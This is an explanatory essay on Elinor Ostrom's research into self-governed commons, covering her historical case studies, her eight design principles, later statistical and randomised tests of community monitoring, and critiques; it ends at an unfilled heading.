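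Ostrom and her colleagues selected a much smaller set of case studies, all based on long fieldwork, and recorded each on a standard form so they could compare them. According to *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), the group wanted to know which type of rule worked best. The long-lasting systems seemed to have something in common, but it was not any specific rule.

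The users of lasting self-governed commons often lacked the right to sell, which many economists considered essential, as Ostrom recalled in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong 2009). She and Edella Schlager therefore divided property into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell or lease any of these rights. Schlager found that inshore fishers with only the first three could organise themselves. The right to exclude others helped them further, while the right to sell mattered less than the literature claimed.

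Ostrom's oldest cases are good evidence of what keeps a working system going. They cannot show how often users succeed, because she chose them for having lasted, or how the first users came to agree, because nobody recorded it.

### Cows and cheese in Törbel

The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. Families owned their fields and gardens privately but held the summer pastures and forests in common. In 1483 residents signed articles that set up an association to regulate the common land. An outsider who bought a field in the village gained no right to the commons unless existing members admitted him.

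A rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who did and kept half the fine. Herdsmen looked after all the cows together and made cheese from the milk, and each family's share of the cheese depended on how many cows it had sent. The village therefore had to count the cows as soon as they reached the mountain, which also made it easy to spot any family that had sent too many.

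All citizens voted on the village statutes. The cattle owners met every year to discuss the rules and elect officials, and each owner contributed work or money to the pasture's upkeep in proportion to the number of cattle he sent. To harvest timber, a forester marked the trees that were ready to cut, teams from the eligible households felled them and stacked the logs in roughly equal piles, and a lottery decided who got which pile. Because the teams didn't know who would get which pile, they had no reason to make one bigger than the rest.

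Netting rejected the idea that the common pasture was a relic, because the villagers had known both private and common ownership for at least five centuries. They kept common ownership for land that had low or unreliable yields and that people could use well only in large tracts. The land stayed productive throughout. The rules may not be the only reason, because until the nineteenth century late marriage, celibacy, long gaps between births and emigration also limited the demand for grazing.

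### The canals of Valencia

On the dry plain around Valencia, in eastern Spain, stealing water could save a farmer's whole crop. Eighty-four irrigators from two canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules on who had a right to water, how they would share it in good and bad years, and what fines they would charge. Some of the rules were already old, and Ostrom thought farmers there had probably been meeting to set such rules for close to 1,000 years by the time she wrote.

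The right to water came with certain land. When water was low, which was most of the time, it passed from farm to farm in a fixed order, from the head of a channel to its end. A farmer could take as much as his crops needed as long as he wasted none, but if he wasn't ready when the water arrived, he had to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need got water first, and officials limited how long each farmer could irrigate.

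The farmers on each of seven main canals elected a chief officer, called a syndic, who had to farm land on that canal himself. He employed guards to patrol the canal. The farmers watched the guards and one another while they waited for their turns. Anyone with a complaint could take it to a court of syndics that met every Thursday outside the cathedral. The court used no lawyers and decided at once, and the syndic of the canal in dispute took no part in the decision.

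Fine books from 1443 and 1486 survive for Castellón, a nearby irrigation area with a similar organisation. They list 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second, and about 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated how often farmers could have done so. With roughly 1,000 irrigators and a turn about every two weeks, each had some 25 chances a year, or 25,000 in all. The recorded rate of theft was therefore

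200/25,000 = 0.8 percent

Even if the guards missed three thefts for every one they caught, the theft rate would be only 3.2 percent. Yet the usual fine was at most a few pennies, and it varied with how serious the offence was and probably with what the offender could pay. Two thirds of those fined in a year had only one recorded fine that year.

### Taking turns at Alanya

About 100 fishers worked the inshore waters of Alanya, Turkey, in small boats. In the early 1970s they fought, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets, and the competition raised everyone's costs. Members of the local fishing cooperative then spent more than a decade trying out rules.

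Under the system they arrived at, the fishers listed everyone with a license each September, including those outside the cooperative. They also named every usable site, spacing the sites so that one net would not block the fish from the next. Then they drew lots for starting places. Each day, every boat moved one site east until January and one site west from then until May, so all had an equal chance at the best spots.

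The fishers needed no guards because whoever had the turn at a good site would arrive early in the morning and find anyone who had taken his place. The others would support him because they wanted the same protection when their own turns came. They settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse. Every year they approved the list of sites and left a copy with the mayor and the police. Ostrom doubted that officials could have drawn up the list themselves without assigning staff to fish there for a long period.

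Rotation has a similar effect on a canal. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the water longer, and the next farmer would like to start early, but each is there to stop the other. Suppose 200 farmers share a canal and one of them takes an extra hour of water, worth $20. If the loss falls evenly on the other 199, each loses about 10 cents and has little reason to check. If every farmer has fixed hours, the whole $20 loss falls on the next in line, who is best placed to notice because he is already at the gate waiting for his turn. A group large enough to be latent in Olson's sense can then rely on pairs of neighbours to do much of the monitoring.

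Ostrom nevertheless called Alanya's arrangements fragile. The rules shared out the fishing sites but didn't limit the number of boats, and the fishers had no regular forum for changing the rules if more people wanted to join.

### How Mawelle lost control of its beach

The fishers of Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, had a fair rotation too, but still ended up with far too many nets. They used beach seines, half-mile-long nets that took at least eight men to haul. The beach had room for only two at a time, so the owners launched their nets in a fixed order that gave each one a turn at the better site and at dawn, when catches were usually largest. Every owner knew which nets came before and after his own. Paul Alexander, who studied the village for two years, saw no disputes about the order, although violence was otherwise common there.

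Each net had eight shares. With 20 nets, a man who owned one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons inherited it jointly, each would get 1/320. But if one of them joined in building another net, there would be 168 shares, and each son could own a whole share. Together they would nearly double their portion of the catch, mostly by reducing the other families' portions. Each family therefore had the same reason to add a net as Hardin's herdsman had to add an animal.

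A 1933 law limited the nets at each beach to those already in use, and Mawelle registered 32. The law also let people from outside the old fishing families buy shares. Officials did not enforce the limit, and after the price of fish rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, people built new nets faster. By 1945 Mawelle had 71. The fishers petitioned the government repeatedly, and in 1946 an official agreed to cap the number at 77. People who offered officials enough could still occasionally add a net, and in the mid-1960s two local faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more.

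The older owners tried to keep the new nets out by restarting the sequence before those nets had their turn. This worked twice, but the third attempt led to a brawl at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets were included. By 1971 the village had about 100 nets, although 20 to 30 would have been enough, and the average net went out only seven times that year.

The fishers understood what was happening, and many had tried to stop it. They could watch one another and keep to a rotation, but they had no authority to turn away a newcomer whom politicians supported. Once their rotation was written into law, they also lost the right to change it themselves.

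### The eight principles

Ostrom looked for features that the long-lasting systems shared and the failed ones lacked. She called these features design principles, although the users had mostly arrived at them by trial and error.

| Principle | What it requires | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Members can recognise intruders and keep the benefits of their own restraint |
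| 2. Rules that fit | Limits suit local conditions, and people who receive more contribute more | The rules work in practice, and users think them fair |
| 3. A say in the rules | Most people who live under the rules can help change them | Users can correct a bad rule instead of evading it |
| 4. Monitoring | The monitors are users or answer to them | Cheats risk discovery, and honest users learn whether others are complying |
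| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise for serious or repeated breaches | A first offender gets a warning and has little reason to turn against the system |
| 6. Ways to settle disputes | Users can get a quick, cheap decision nearby | People can agree on what a rule means before each interprets it to suit himself |
| 7. Recognition | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules | People who dislike a rule cannot easily get officials to overturn it |
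| 8. Nested groups | In larger systems, small groups belong to bigger ones | Small groups handle local problems, and bigger ones handle problems that cross boundaries |

Neighbouring parts of Spain show why the second principle requires rules to fit local conditions instead of prescribing a particular rule. In Valencia, farmers took as much water as they needed, in a fixed order. In drier Murcia, each farmer could take water for a fixed length of time. Alicante was drier still, but its farmers built a dam in 1594. They then knew roughly how much water an hour would bring, so they could buy and sell hours at a Sunday auction. An auction would have worked less well in Valencia, where a buyer could not have known how much water he was paying for.

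Even a simple rule can cause disputes. Suppose every irrigator must send one person for one day to help clean the canal. One family sends a child, and another sends an adult who goes home after four hours. If nobody can settle whether either family has followed the rule, the families that sent their strongest workers will feel cheated. Eventually families will send only children and old people, and the canal will silt up.

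Nested groups are Ostrom's answer to part of Olson's argument about group size. Murcia had 13,300 farms, far too many for their owners to bargain together. But each farmer belonged to one of about 30 local irrigation communities, and the heads of these communities met once a year to deal with shared matters. It is much easier to organise neighbours on one canal and then join the groups together than to organise thousands of strangers at once.

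The seventh principle explains much of what went wrong at Mawelle, and Canada's Atlantic fisheries had similar trouble. Many villages there had rules about who could fish near the shore, but the national government treated the whole coast as if it had no rules and began to issue licences. People who feared that licences would later be limited took out ones they did not need. In Newfoundland, the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, although one estimate put the number actually fishing at 11,197. Ostrom agreed that the deep-sea fishery needed government control, but she objected to a single policy for deep-sea and inshore fishing.

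Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and did not claim that a system must satisfy all of them to last. The long-lasting systems she studied were bound to fit the principles, since she had drawn the principles from them. The better evidence is that none of her clear failures met more than three of the principles, but she had only a handful of failures to compare. Later researchers have tested the principles on many more cases.

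### Small fines and conditional promises

A fine of a few pennies cannot have deterred a farmer whose crop was dying. Ostrom explained the high compliance by supposing that users promise to keep the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do. The political scientist Margaret Levi had similarly argued that taxpayers pay willingly if they believe others are paying too, and that the threat of punishment helps them believe it.

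This attitude gives people a private reason to monitor. Someone who checks the canal and finds no theft learns that he can keep following the rules without being exploited. Critics who asked why anyone would take on the work of enforcement had treated such a check as wasted effort. Some communities also rewarded monitors directly. In Castellón the accuser received a third of the fine, and guards in Japanese mountain villages could demand cash or sake from people they caught and keep it.

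A small first fine fits the same explanation. It ends the breach and shows the offender that he was noticed, which suggests that other cheats are likely to be caught too. Someone who usually keeps the rules but has had a desperate year might resent the whole system if he were fined heavily. Repeat offenders are a greater danger because others may conclude that cheating is worthwhile, so their penalties have to be heavier. The Japanese villages could seize an offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine, and in the worst cases could banish him.

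They also used some judgement in punishing offences. In the village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on the commons before the official opening day. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school.

A few breaches may do no harm, while a few more can wreck the system. Suppose that 50 of 100 irrigators will keep the rules if at least 90 people did so last season, and the other 50 will if at least 60 did. If 8 people steal water in a bad year, 92 have complied, and everyone keeps the rules the next season. If 15 steal, only 85 have complied, so the first 50 stop complying the next season. That leaves only 50 who comply, so the others stop a season later. If guards prevent 5 of those 15 thefts, 90 people have complied, which is enough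 for everyone to keep the rules the next season.

Real users were more patient than the ferry companies in the earlier model, which went back to racing for good after a single breach. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village knew the others were sneaking out at night to cut trees. Inspectors said nothing because they sympathised and expected the trouble to pass. The villagers took only what they desperately needed. Another village was much stricter during a severe drought. One broken dike could have ruined other farmers, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night.

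Ostrom inferred these conditional promises from how people behaved, and nobody had measured how much cheating each villager would tolerate. Concern for one's reputation or a sense of duty would also make people comply. But these motives cannot have been enough, or the villages would hardly have paid for guards and courts.

### Irrigation in Nepal

Case studies of successful villages don't show whether a government agency would have done better with the same land and water. Wai Fung Lam's 1998 study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal is better evidence on this question, because farmers ran some of the systems and a national agency ran others. Ostrom reports that, after Lam allowed for differences in the environment, the farmer-run systems did significantly better in physical condition, in how much water farmers received in different seasons, and in how much the land produced.

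Who governed a system also explained more of the difference in performance than its physical size, the terrain or the number of farmers. The systems had up to 475 irrigators, and within that range Lam found no significant relationship between the number of irrigators and any of his measures. The farmers succeeded with basic equipment, typically diverting streams with temporary barriers of mud, trees and stones, while foreign aid had paid for modern engineering on many government systems.

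Ostrom's explanation for the difference was that the farmers had long-term claims to their systems, could talk to one another, made their own agreements, appointed monitors and punished people who broke the rules. However, Lam did not assign systems to farmers or officials at random. If farmers tended to organise where cooperation was already easier, his statistical controls may not have removed all of that advantage. The result is still strong evidence against the assumption that a government agency will manage shared water better than its users.

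### What the field evidence was meant to refute

Ostrom thought Hardin's and Olson's models fit users who do not trust one another and cannot talk or make binding agreements. She cited the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries as cases the models predict. She objected to using the same models for people who meet every week, expect their grandchildren to farm the same land and can change their own rules.

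Each of Ostrom's cases was a resource within a single country, and the largest had about 15,000 users. Most users depended heavily on the resource for their living. She wanted to refute the belief that only private ownership or central government control could save such resources from ruin, not to argue that users should do without government. Most of her successful systems combined private and public bodies, and the water producers near Los Angeles relied on courts to help settle their rights.

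Ostrom did not claim that self-governance produces the best possible result, or that users who are free to govern themselves will always succeed. Groundwater users in the Mojave Desert, northeast of Los Angeles, had access to the same courts and could also set up public water agencies. Their agency sued to settle water rights for 15 basins at once, before people agreed on whether all the basins were short of water or whose rights came first. The dispute led to recall elections, and the agency suspended its lawsuit in 1974. When she wrote in 1990, the users were still pumping out water faster than nature replaced it.

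## How well Ostrom's design principles predict success

By 2010, Cox and colleagues had found 91 studies published after Ostrom's book that were relevant to her eight principles. They had also found 77 cases that they could code individually. In each case, one or more communities managed a shared resource such as a forest, a fishery or an irrigation system.

They recorded whether each case was a long-term success or a clear failure, and whether it had each of the principles. They left an entry blank if the original author had not given that information. They split three of the eight principles in two, which made eleven. Monitoring, for example, was split into whether anyone watched the users and whether the monitors were users themselves or answered to them.

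### Success with and without each principle

In 38 cases, Cox and colleagues knew both the outcome and whether the monitors answered to the users. The monitors answered to the users in 28 of these cases, and 27 of those succeeded. Only two of the other ten succeeded. So 35 of the 38 cases fit Ostrom's theory, because the principle and success were either both present or both missing.

The table makes the same comparison for all eleven, using Cox and colleagues' counts.

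| Principle | Cases with data | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear who may use the resource | 63 | 79% | 8% |
| 1b. Clear where the resource ends | 42 | 71% | 36% |
| 2a. Rules fit local conditions | 30 | 80% | 0% |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 22 | 92% | 10% |
| 3. A say in the rules | 49 | 74% | 27% |
| 4a. Someone monitors | 63 | 76% | 14% |
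| 4b. Monitors answer to the users | 38 | 96% | 20% |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 36 | 65% | 25% |
| 6. Ways to settle disputes | 42 | 76% | 25% |
| 7. Recognition by governments | 51 | 68% | 30% |
| 8. Nested groups | 51 | 68% | 36% |

For each principle, success was more common where it was present than where it was absent, but the evidence is weakest for nested groups. Of 51 cases, 34 fit the theory. Because most of the 51 had nested groups and most succeeded, about 29 would have fit even if nesting and success were unrelated. For monitors who answer to the users, 35 of 38 cases fit, compared with about 24 expected by chance. Ostrom proposed nested groups only for larger systems, though, and a small pasture may do well without them.

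Two forests in the hills of Nepal suggest that it matters whom the monitors answer to. In one, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and checked their work. In the other, Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and the users had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people were starting to take too much from Dhulikhel. But the municipality had also banned all harvesting there, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. Dhulikhel therefore lacked both monitors accountable to the users and rules that fitted local conditions, and comparing two forests cannot separate the effects.

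### Which combinations go with success

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the same cases: 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries. A team of three coders read each one. The researchers used a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource was not deteriorating and that the users had no problems with conflict or trust. Thirty-nine cases met it.

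The successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, and the failures had 4.3. Baggio and colleagues write that every case with ten or eleven succeeded, but their breakdown gives a success rate of 86 percent for irrigation systems with more than nine principles and 83 percent for forests, so one of the two must be wrong. Either way, cases with fewer than six principles succeeded much less often, at rates of 30 percent for irrigation systems, 20 percent for forests and zero for fisheries.

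Some of this gap may come from how fully authors described their cases, because coders could not count a principle that an author never mentioned. In 13 of the 20 fisheries, for instance, the coders could not tell whether the monitors answered to the users. If authors write more about rules that are working, successful cases will appear to have more principles than they do.

Baggio and colleagues looked for combinations of principles using qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each case as a list of yes-or-no answers and searches for sets of answers that go with success. If every village with both clear boundaries and monitors succeeded, and every village with only one of them failed, counting the principles one at a time would link each to success but miss that neither works alone. Baggio and colleagues concluded that success requires clusters of principles, and that one can infer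 very little from the presence or absence of a single one.

The principles in the cluster depended partly on how much the resource moves. Clear limits on who may use the resource mattered more for highly mobile ones such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for forests and water held in a canal system. This is probably because a guard can find a fresh stump or an open gate, but nobody can tell by looking at the sea how many fish a boat took last week. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions were important for all three kinds of resource.

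The conclusions about particular combinations are more tentative than the averages. Eleven yes-or-no answers can combine in 2,048 ways, and only 27 cases had an answer to every question. Baggio and colleagues therefore ran the analysis three times: on the complete cases, on all 69 with every blank counted as a no, and on all 69 with every blank counted as a yes. This tests whether a result holds at both extremes, but it cannot recover information missing from the original studies.

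### Why published cases can mislead

These cases are not a random sample of the world's forests and fisheries. If researchers prefer to write up cases that make sense to them, monitoring could appear to matter even when it makes no difference. For example, there might be 100 cases with accountable monitors and 100 without, with 50 successes in each group. Researchers might write up 40 of the 50 successes with monitors and 40 of the 50 failures without them, but only 10 of the 50 failures with monitors and 10 of the 50 successes without them. Among the published cases, 80 percent of those with monitors would be successes, compared with 20 percent of those without, although the true success rate is 50 percent for both.

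Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this worry, that Ostrom's followers looked for cases that proved her right. Cox and colleagues scored how strongly each study supported the principles, from 1 to 5. The 60 studies that explicitly evaluated the principles averaged 3.60, lower than the 3.97 average for the 31 that did not. But even researchers who have never read Ostrom may find a clear success or failure easier to publish than a mixed result.

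The results also depend on how researchers code the cases. When their impression of a case differed from its author's, Cox and colleagues followed the author. This kept out their own views, but it made the coding depend on the author's. An author who believes that a forest is thriving because villagers help make the rules may describe those rules generously. Coding judgements also vary between teams. Cox and colleagues could compare clear resource boundaries with the outcome in only 42 of their 77 cases, while Baggio and colleagues coded those boundaries in all 69 of theirs.

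The stricter definition of success risks being circular. A group with good ways to settle disputes tends to have less conflict, so a definition that excludes conflict partly builds the sixth principle into the outcome. Baggio and colleagues also refer to a companion paper on their coding, in which collective-choice arrangements count as evidence of success, even though having a say in the rules is itself one of the principles.

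Language models can read many more case studies than teams of people can, but they may supply answers that the studies don't contain. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* compared human and machine answers to the same questions. When asked how a community monitored its fishery, a human reader marked four of five entries "indiscernible". GPT-4, which is now several generations old, answered that the community used "various marine resource management methods". A newer model might make this mistake less often, but a larger set of cases will help only if the coder, human or machine, marks missing information as missing.

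Even perfect coding would not show whether good rules caused good results. A village whose members already trust one another may find it easy to appoint monitors and easy to protect its forest, with the monitors adding little. Comparing villages with and without monitors can also make useful monitors look harmful. Agrawal and Yadama found in 1997 that forests in one part of the Indian Himalaya were in better condition the longer villagers had employed a guard. In 2006, Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community forests and found that those with guards were in worse condition, which they explained by suggesting that villagers hired guards because the forest was already in trouble.

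### Introducing monitors at random

One way to avoid this problem is to choose at random which communities get monitors. Trusting villages and damaged forests should then be about equally common among communities with and without monitors. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues did this in six countries for *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, with 400 communities assigned to receive monitoring and 347 assigned to go without.

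| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Cutting by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

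Purohit explains in a brief with the same title that non-governmental organisations or governments trained local monitors and paid them to check the resource for at least a year. The programme then shared their findings with the community. In five of the countries, at least 80 percent of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter. In Brazil, the exception, the organisations running the programme had a weaker presence on the ground, and the equipment did not work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that groundwater is hard to monitor and measure.

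Taking the six countries together, Slough and colleagues found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased people's knowledge of it and satisfaction with it "by modest amounts". The effects were greatest where overuse was most serious. Monitoring did not consistently make people more willing to protect the resource; their willingness rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

Peru nevertheless had a large reduction in forest loss. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* describes how monitors received monthly satellite alerts and patrolled to investigate them. Their communities then decided whether to deal with the threat themselves or call the authorities. According to Rainforest Foundation (2021), a partner in the programme, forest loss was 52 percent lower than in similar communities in the first year, a difference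 of about 8.4 hectares per community, and 21 percent lower in the second, a difference of about 3.3 hectares.

The result from Uganda is harder to reconcile with the case studies. Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, worked in 110 villages that already met most of Ostrom's principles at least in part. The villages had clear boundaries, some say in the rules, graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes, but they lacked accountable monitors. Guards watched the forest in most villages, but they were mainly outsiders, and residents volunteered to monitor in only 8 percent of the villages.

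In the trial, six residents of each chosen village served as monitors and learned to measure forest use along fixed paths. They were supposed to present their findings every month on a poster and at a village meeting, but reported nine times a year on average. In the villages with monitors, 74 percent of households said that somebody measured the forest, compared with 28 percent elsewhere. Yet the effect on forest use was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant. If forest use followed a bell curve, a change of that size would move the average village past at most 4 percent of the others.

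Eisenbarth and colleagues also used satellite images to measure forest loss beyond the monitored paths. Near the paths, they found tentative evidence that monitoring saved about 450 square metres of forest per village. But in less closely watched forest nearby, including forest next to villages outside the study, an extra 12,600 square metres was lost per village. They tentatively attribute at least part of that increase to villagers who moved their cutting elsewhere for fear of punishment. This displacement is unlikely to explain all of the extra loss, which was 28 times as large as the saving. A case study of the monitored forest alone could have classed the monitoring as a success.

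However, that fear may not have been widespread. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) re-examined the data from all six countries and found none in which monitoring significantly changed how likely people thought punishment was. In countries where that perception rose more, people also learned more about the resource, but a pattern across only six countries is weak evidence. If the monitors did not make punishment seem more likely, the programmes mostly tested information and discussion, whereas Ostrom had expected monitors to work alongside sanctions.

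The trials didn't test the part of self-governance that is hardest to explain with the standard theory, which is that villagers choose and pay for monitors themselves, because outsiders paid for the monitoring. Monitors appointed by villagers might do more, because the villagers have already shown that they care about the result, and the monitoring might last longer than a year. But part of the contrast between 27 successes in 28 cases and 2 in 10 probably comes from the kind of community that appoints such monitors. The trials give good reason to think that monitoring can help but probably won't rescue a failing commons by itself.

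### Power and local context

Some critics doubted that a list of principles was the right thing to test. The political scientist Arun Agrawal objected in 2002 that Ostrom had presented her principles as general features of successful commons, instead of explaining how the effect of each depends on other conditions. The finding that monitoring matters more for forests than for tuna supports his objection. Conditions outside the community matter too. In a study of 48 irrigation communities in southern India, Bardhan found that cooperation tended to be weaker where people had closer connections to towns and markets. Farmers who can earn a living elsewhere depend less on the canal being maintained.

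The development scholar Frances Cleaver was more concerned with power, since a village may have an assembly open to everyone while a few influential families or officials make the decisions. Cox and colleagues reply that critics of this kind claim only that real participation is often missing where it officially exists, not that it does harm. They cite three communities in Maharashtra, India, whose rules all included graduated penalties. Only the community that strictly applied the penalties managed its forest successfully.

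The reply that the principles existed only on paper is reasonable, but if defenders can explain away every failure this way, no failure can count against the principles. A fair test would have coders judge how the rules worked in practice before learning what happened to the forest.

Power also affects what counts as success. Cox and colleagues looked for successful long-term environmental management, so a forest that recovered because rich families kept poor ones out could count as a success. Under the stricter definition in Baggio and colleagues' study, it would not count if the poor families protested openly, but it might if they were too frightened to protest.

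Cleaver's fieldwork in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe raises a different doubt. People there preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus about water rather than set and impose penalties. The village that cooperated best over water also stood out for its other joint activities and lively social occasions. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor had similarly argued in 1992 that the real common feature of Ostrom's successful groups was their members' vulnerability to one another. On this view, close ties come before the principles and explain why some groups can meet them at all.

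Cox and colleagues accept that the principles are incomplete but deny that this undermines the evidence for them. They point out that the nine mainly theoretical studies in their collection averaged 2.33 out of 5 for support, while each type of empirical study averaged at least 3.5. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that the principles predict success, but a weaker answer to Cleaver, because a study that records rules and harvests may contain little about family ties or who is afraid of whom. If close-knit villages tend both to write good rules and to look after their forests, the rules will predict success, but copying them into a divided village may achieve little.

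The principle of clear boundaries drew the most criticism. Herders in the African Sahel use overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed, so a development agency that insisted on fixed boundaries might do harm. Critics such as Matthew Turner wanted boundaries that could move, not open access. Cox and colleagues kept the boundary principle but recommended treating the whole list as probabilistic and identifying the kind of problem a community has before choosing a remedy. An agency that imposed identical boundaries and penalties everywhere would violate the second principle, which calls for rules that fit local conditions.

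## When users organise, and what changes at international scale

Ostrom's oldest cases show how users keep rules going, but not why they make them. She tried to explain that in 2002. She did not expect most users of shared resources to make rules, and she wrote that in many settings people will go on overusing a resource unless something changes what they stand to gain or lose.

### Eleven conditions that favour new rules

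By then, researchers who knew the field evidence largely agreed on the conditions that make self-governance more likely. Ostrom listed eleven, drawing heavily on work by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau.

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| **The resource** | |
| Improvement is still feasible | The resource is neither ruined nor so plentiful that rules would achieve little |
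| Cheap indicators | Users can check its condition often, reliably and at low cost |
| Predictability | The supply of fish, water or timber is fairly regular |
| Limited extent | Users can get to know its boundaries and the differences within it |
| **The users** | |
| Dependence | They get a major part of their living from it |
| Shared understanding | They agree on how it works and how their actions affect it and one another |
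| Patience | They give enough weight to what it will yield in future |
| Similar interests among the powerful | Overuse hurts rich and influential users much as it hurts the rest |
| Trust | They expect one another to keep promises and return favours |
| Autonomy | They can set rules without officials overruling them |
| Experience of organising | They have run other local groups or learned from neighbours who have |

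A group can acquire some of these. Herders who regularly shear their sheep get a reliable sign of the state of the pasture, and farmers who build a reservoir make their water supply more predictable. Users who do not yet trust one another can start with a small change that most of them will follow. Governments can help by collecting information about the resource and supporting local enforcement.

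Ostrom thought a group could organise without all eleven conditions. If the benefits are large and obvious, people may organise even when many of the conditions are missing. The conditions can also conflict. A company with large trawlers may be the richest user of a bay and able to pay for organising, but if its ships can move elsewhere, it may care least about whether the fish survive.

### Whether new rules are worth the trouble

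Each condition matters because it changes the benefits or costs that users expect. In Ostrom's notation, user i compares the benefits of harvesting under new rules, BNᵢ, with the benefits under the old ones, BOᵢ. The difference is the user's incentive to change:

Dᵢ = BNᵢ − BOᵢ

Against this the user sets the cost of negotiating the rules (C1), the short-term cost of adapting to them (C2) and the long-term cost of monitoring and maintaining them (C3). The user has reason to support the new rules if

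Dᵢ > C1ᵢ + C2ᵢ + C3ᵢ

Suppose a fisher expects to gain 40 from a limit on nets. Her share of the costs is 10 for negotiating, 15 for adapting and 10 for monitoring, a total of 35, so she comes out 5 ahead and supports the limit. If boats then start fishing at night and her monitoring cost doubles to 20, her total rises to 45 and she opposes the limit, even though it would help the fish as much as before.

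A user's patience affects the same calculation. The 40 might be what she thinks a gain of 4 a year for ever is worth today, if she discounts the future by 10 percent a year (4/0.10 = 40). Monitoring would then cost her 1 a year. A neighbour who discounts by 20 percent would value the same gain at only 20 and put the cost of monitoring at 5. Negotiating and adapting would still cost him 25 now, so he would lose 10 on balance (20 − 5 − 25 = −10).

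The inequality is hard to test. Ostrom conceded that outsiders can seldom measure these costs and benefits, and a researcher who sees a group organise can always infer that the benefits exceeded the costs. Even when the inequality holds, a user can gain more by free riding. The fisher who comes out 5 ahead by helping to negotiate would come out 15 ahead if the others negotiated without her.

### How many users have to agree

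Some users may gain from a change in the rules while others lose, so whether it happens also depends on how the group makes decisions. Ostrom's minimum coalition is a set of users whose agreement is enough to change the rules. Among ten fishers, it is any six under majority rule and all ten under unanimity. In a village where the headman decides, it is the headman alone. New rules are feasible only if every member of at least one such coalition expects to gain more than he or she gives up.

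Suppose that, after all costs, a limit on nets would leave seven of the ten fishers 5 better off and three 5 worse off. It would pass under majority rule. If the vote had to be unanimous, it would fail unless the seven gave at least 15 of their combined gain of 35 to the other three.

Even a majority may have reason to compensate the losers, who might otherwise break the rules. If it would cost a majority of seven 18 to watch the other three, buying their consent for 15 is cheaper. But if the national police will watch them for free, the seven no longer have this reason to compensate them. Ostrom likewise expected a coalition that pays for its own enforcement to write rules that also benefit non-members, and a coalition that relies on outside enforcement to favour itself. Government help can therefore make rules easier to enforce but less fair.

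Differences between users do not always prevent agreement. In a laboratory version of the fishery, Hackett, Schlager and Walker gave some players three times as many tokens as others. Players who could talk to each other still came close to the best result. Varughese and Ostrom studied 18 forest groups in Nepal and found no link between success and differences in wealth, location or culture.

The economist Gary Libecap was more pessimistic about large and varied groups. He studied negotiations over formal property rights, such as those on oil fields, and found that people would accept a new arrangement only if they expected to do at least as well as under the old one. CGO's *Contracting and the Commons*, a chapter from a research centre at Utah State University, suggests that he and Ostrom may have differed because the groups she studied were smaller or had members who were more alike.

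### Organising too late

While fish are plentiful, a limit on catches brings little benefit, so few people will spend time negotiating one. Once the fish are nearly gone, a limit may again bring too little benefit to be worth the effort. Ostrom therefore expected users to organise only after they had seen substantial scarcity. She warned that users may not adapt in time if conditions change quickly.

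Modern fishing can be that quick. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) cites an estimate, which other fisheries scientists later disputed, that industrial fishing typically cut stocks of large predatory fish by 80 percent within 15 years. That is a loss of about 10 percent a year. The fishers of Alanya spent more than ten years working out their rotation. If users of a stock shrinking by 10 percent a year noticed the decline when a third of the fish had gone, and then took ten years to agree on rules, less than a quarter of the stock would be left.

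Good indicators give users more time, but only if those who set the limits pay attention to them. In the 1980s, Canadian government scientists believed northern cod stocks were recovering, and the government allowed generous catches. Inshore fishers were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the estimates, which relied on data from offshore boats. The fishery collapsed, and the government had to close it.

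In an experiment reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster, without knowing exactly how much was enough. A warning that narrowed the range of possible amounts did not ensure that they would avoid it. Taken with earlier experiments, the results suggest that people may need to know the danger point to within 10 to 30 percent of its value before they reliably act together.

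### From villages to the whole planet

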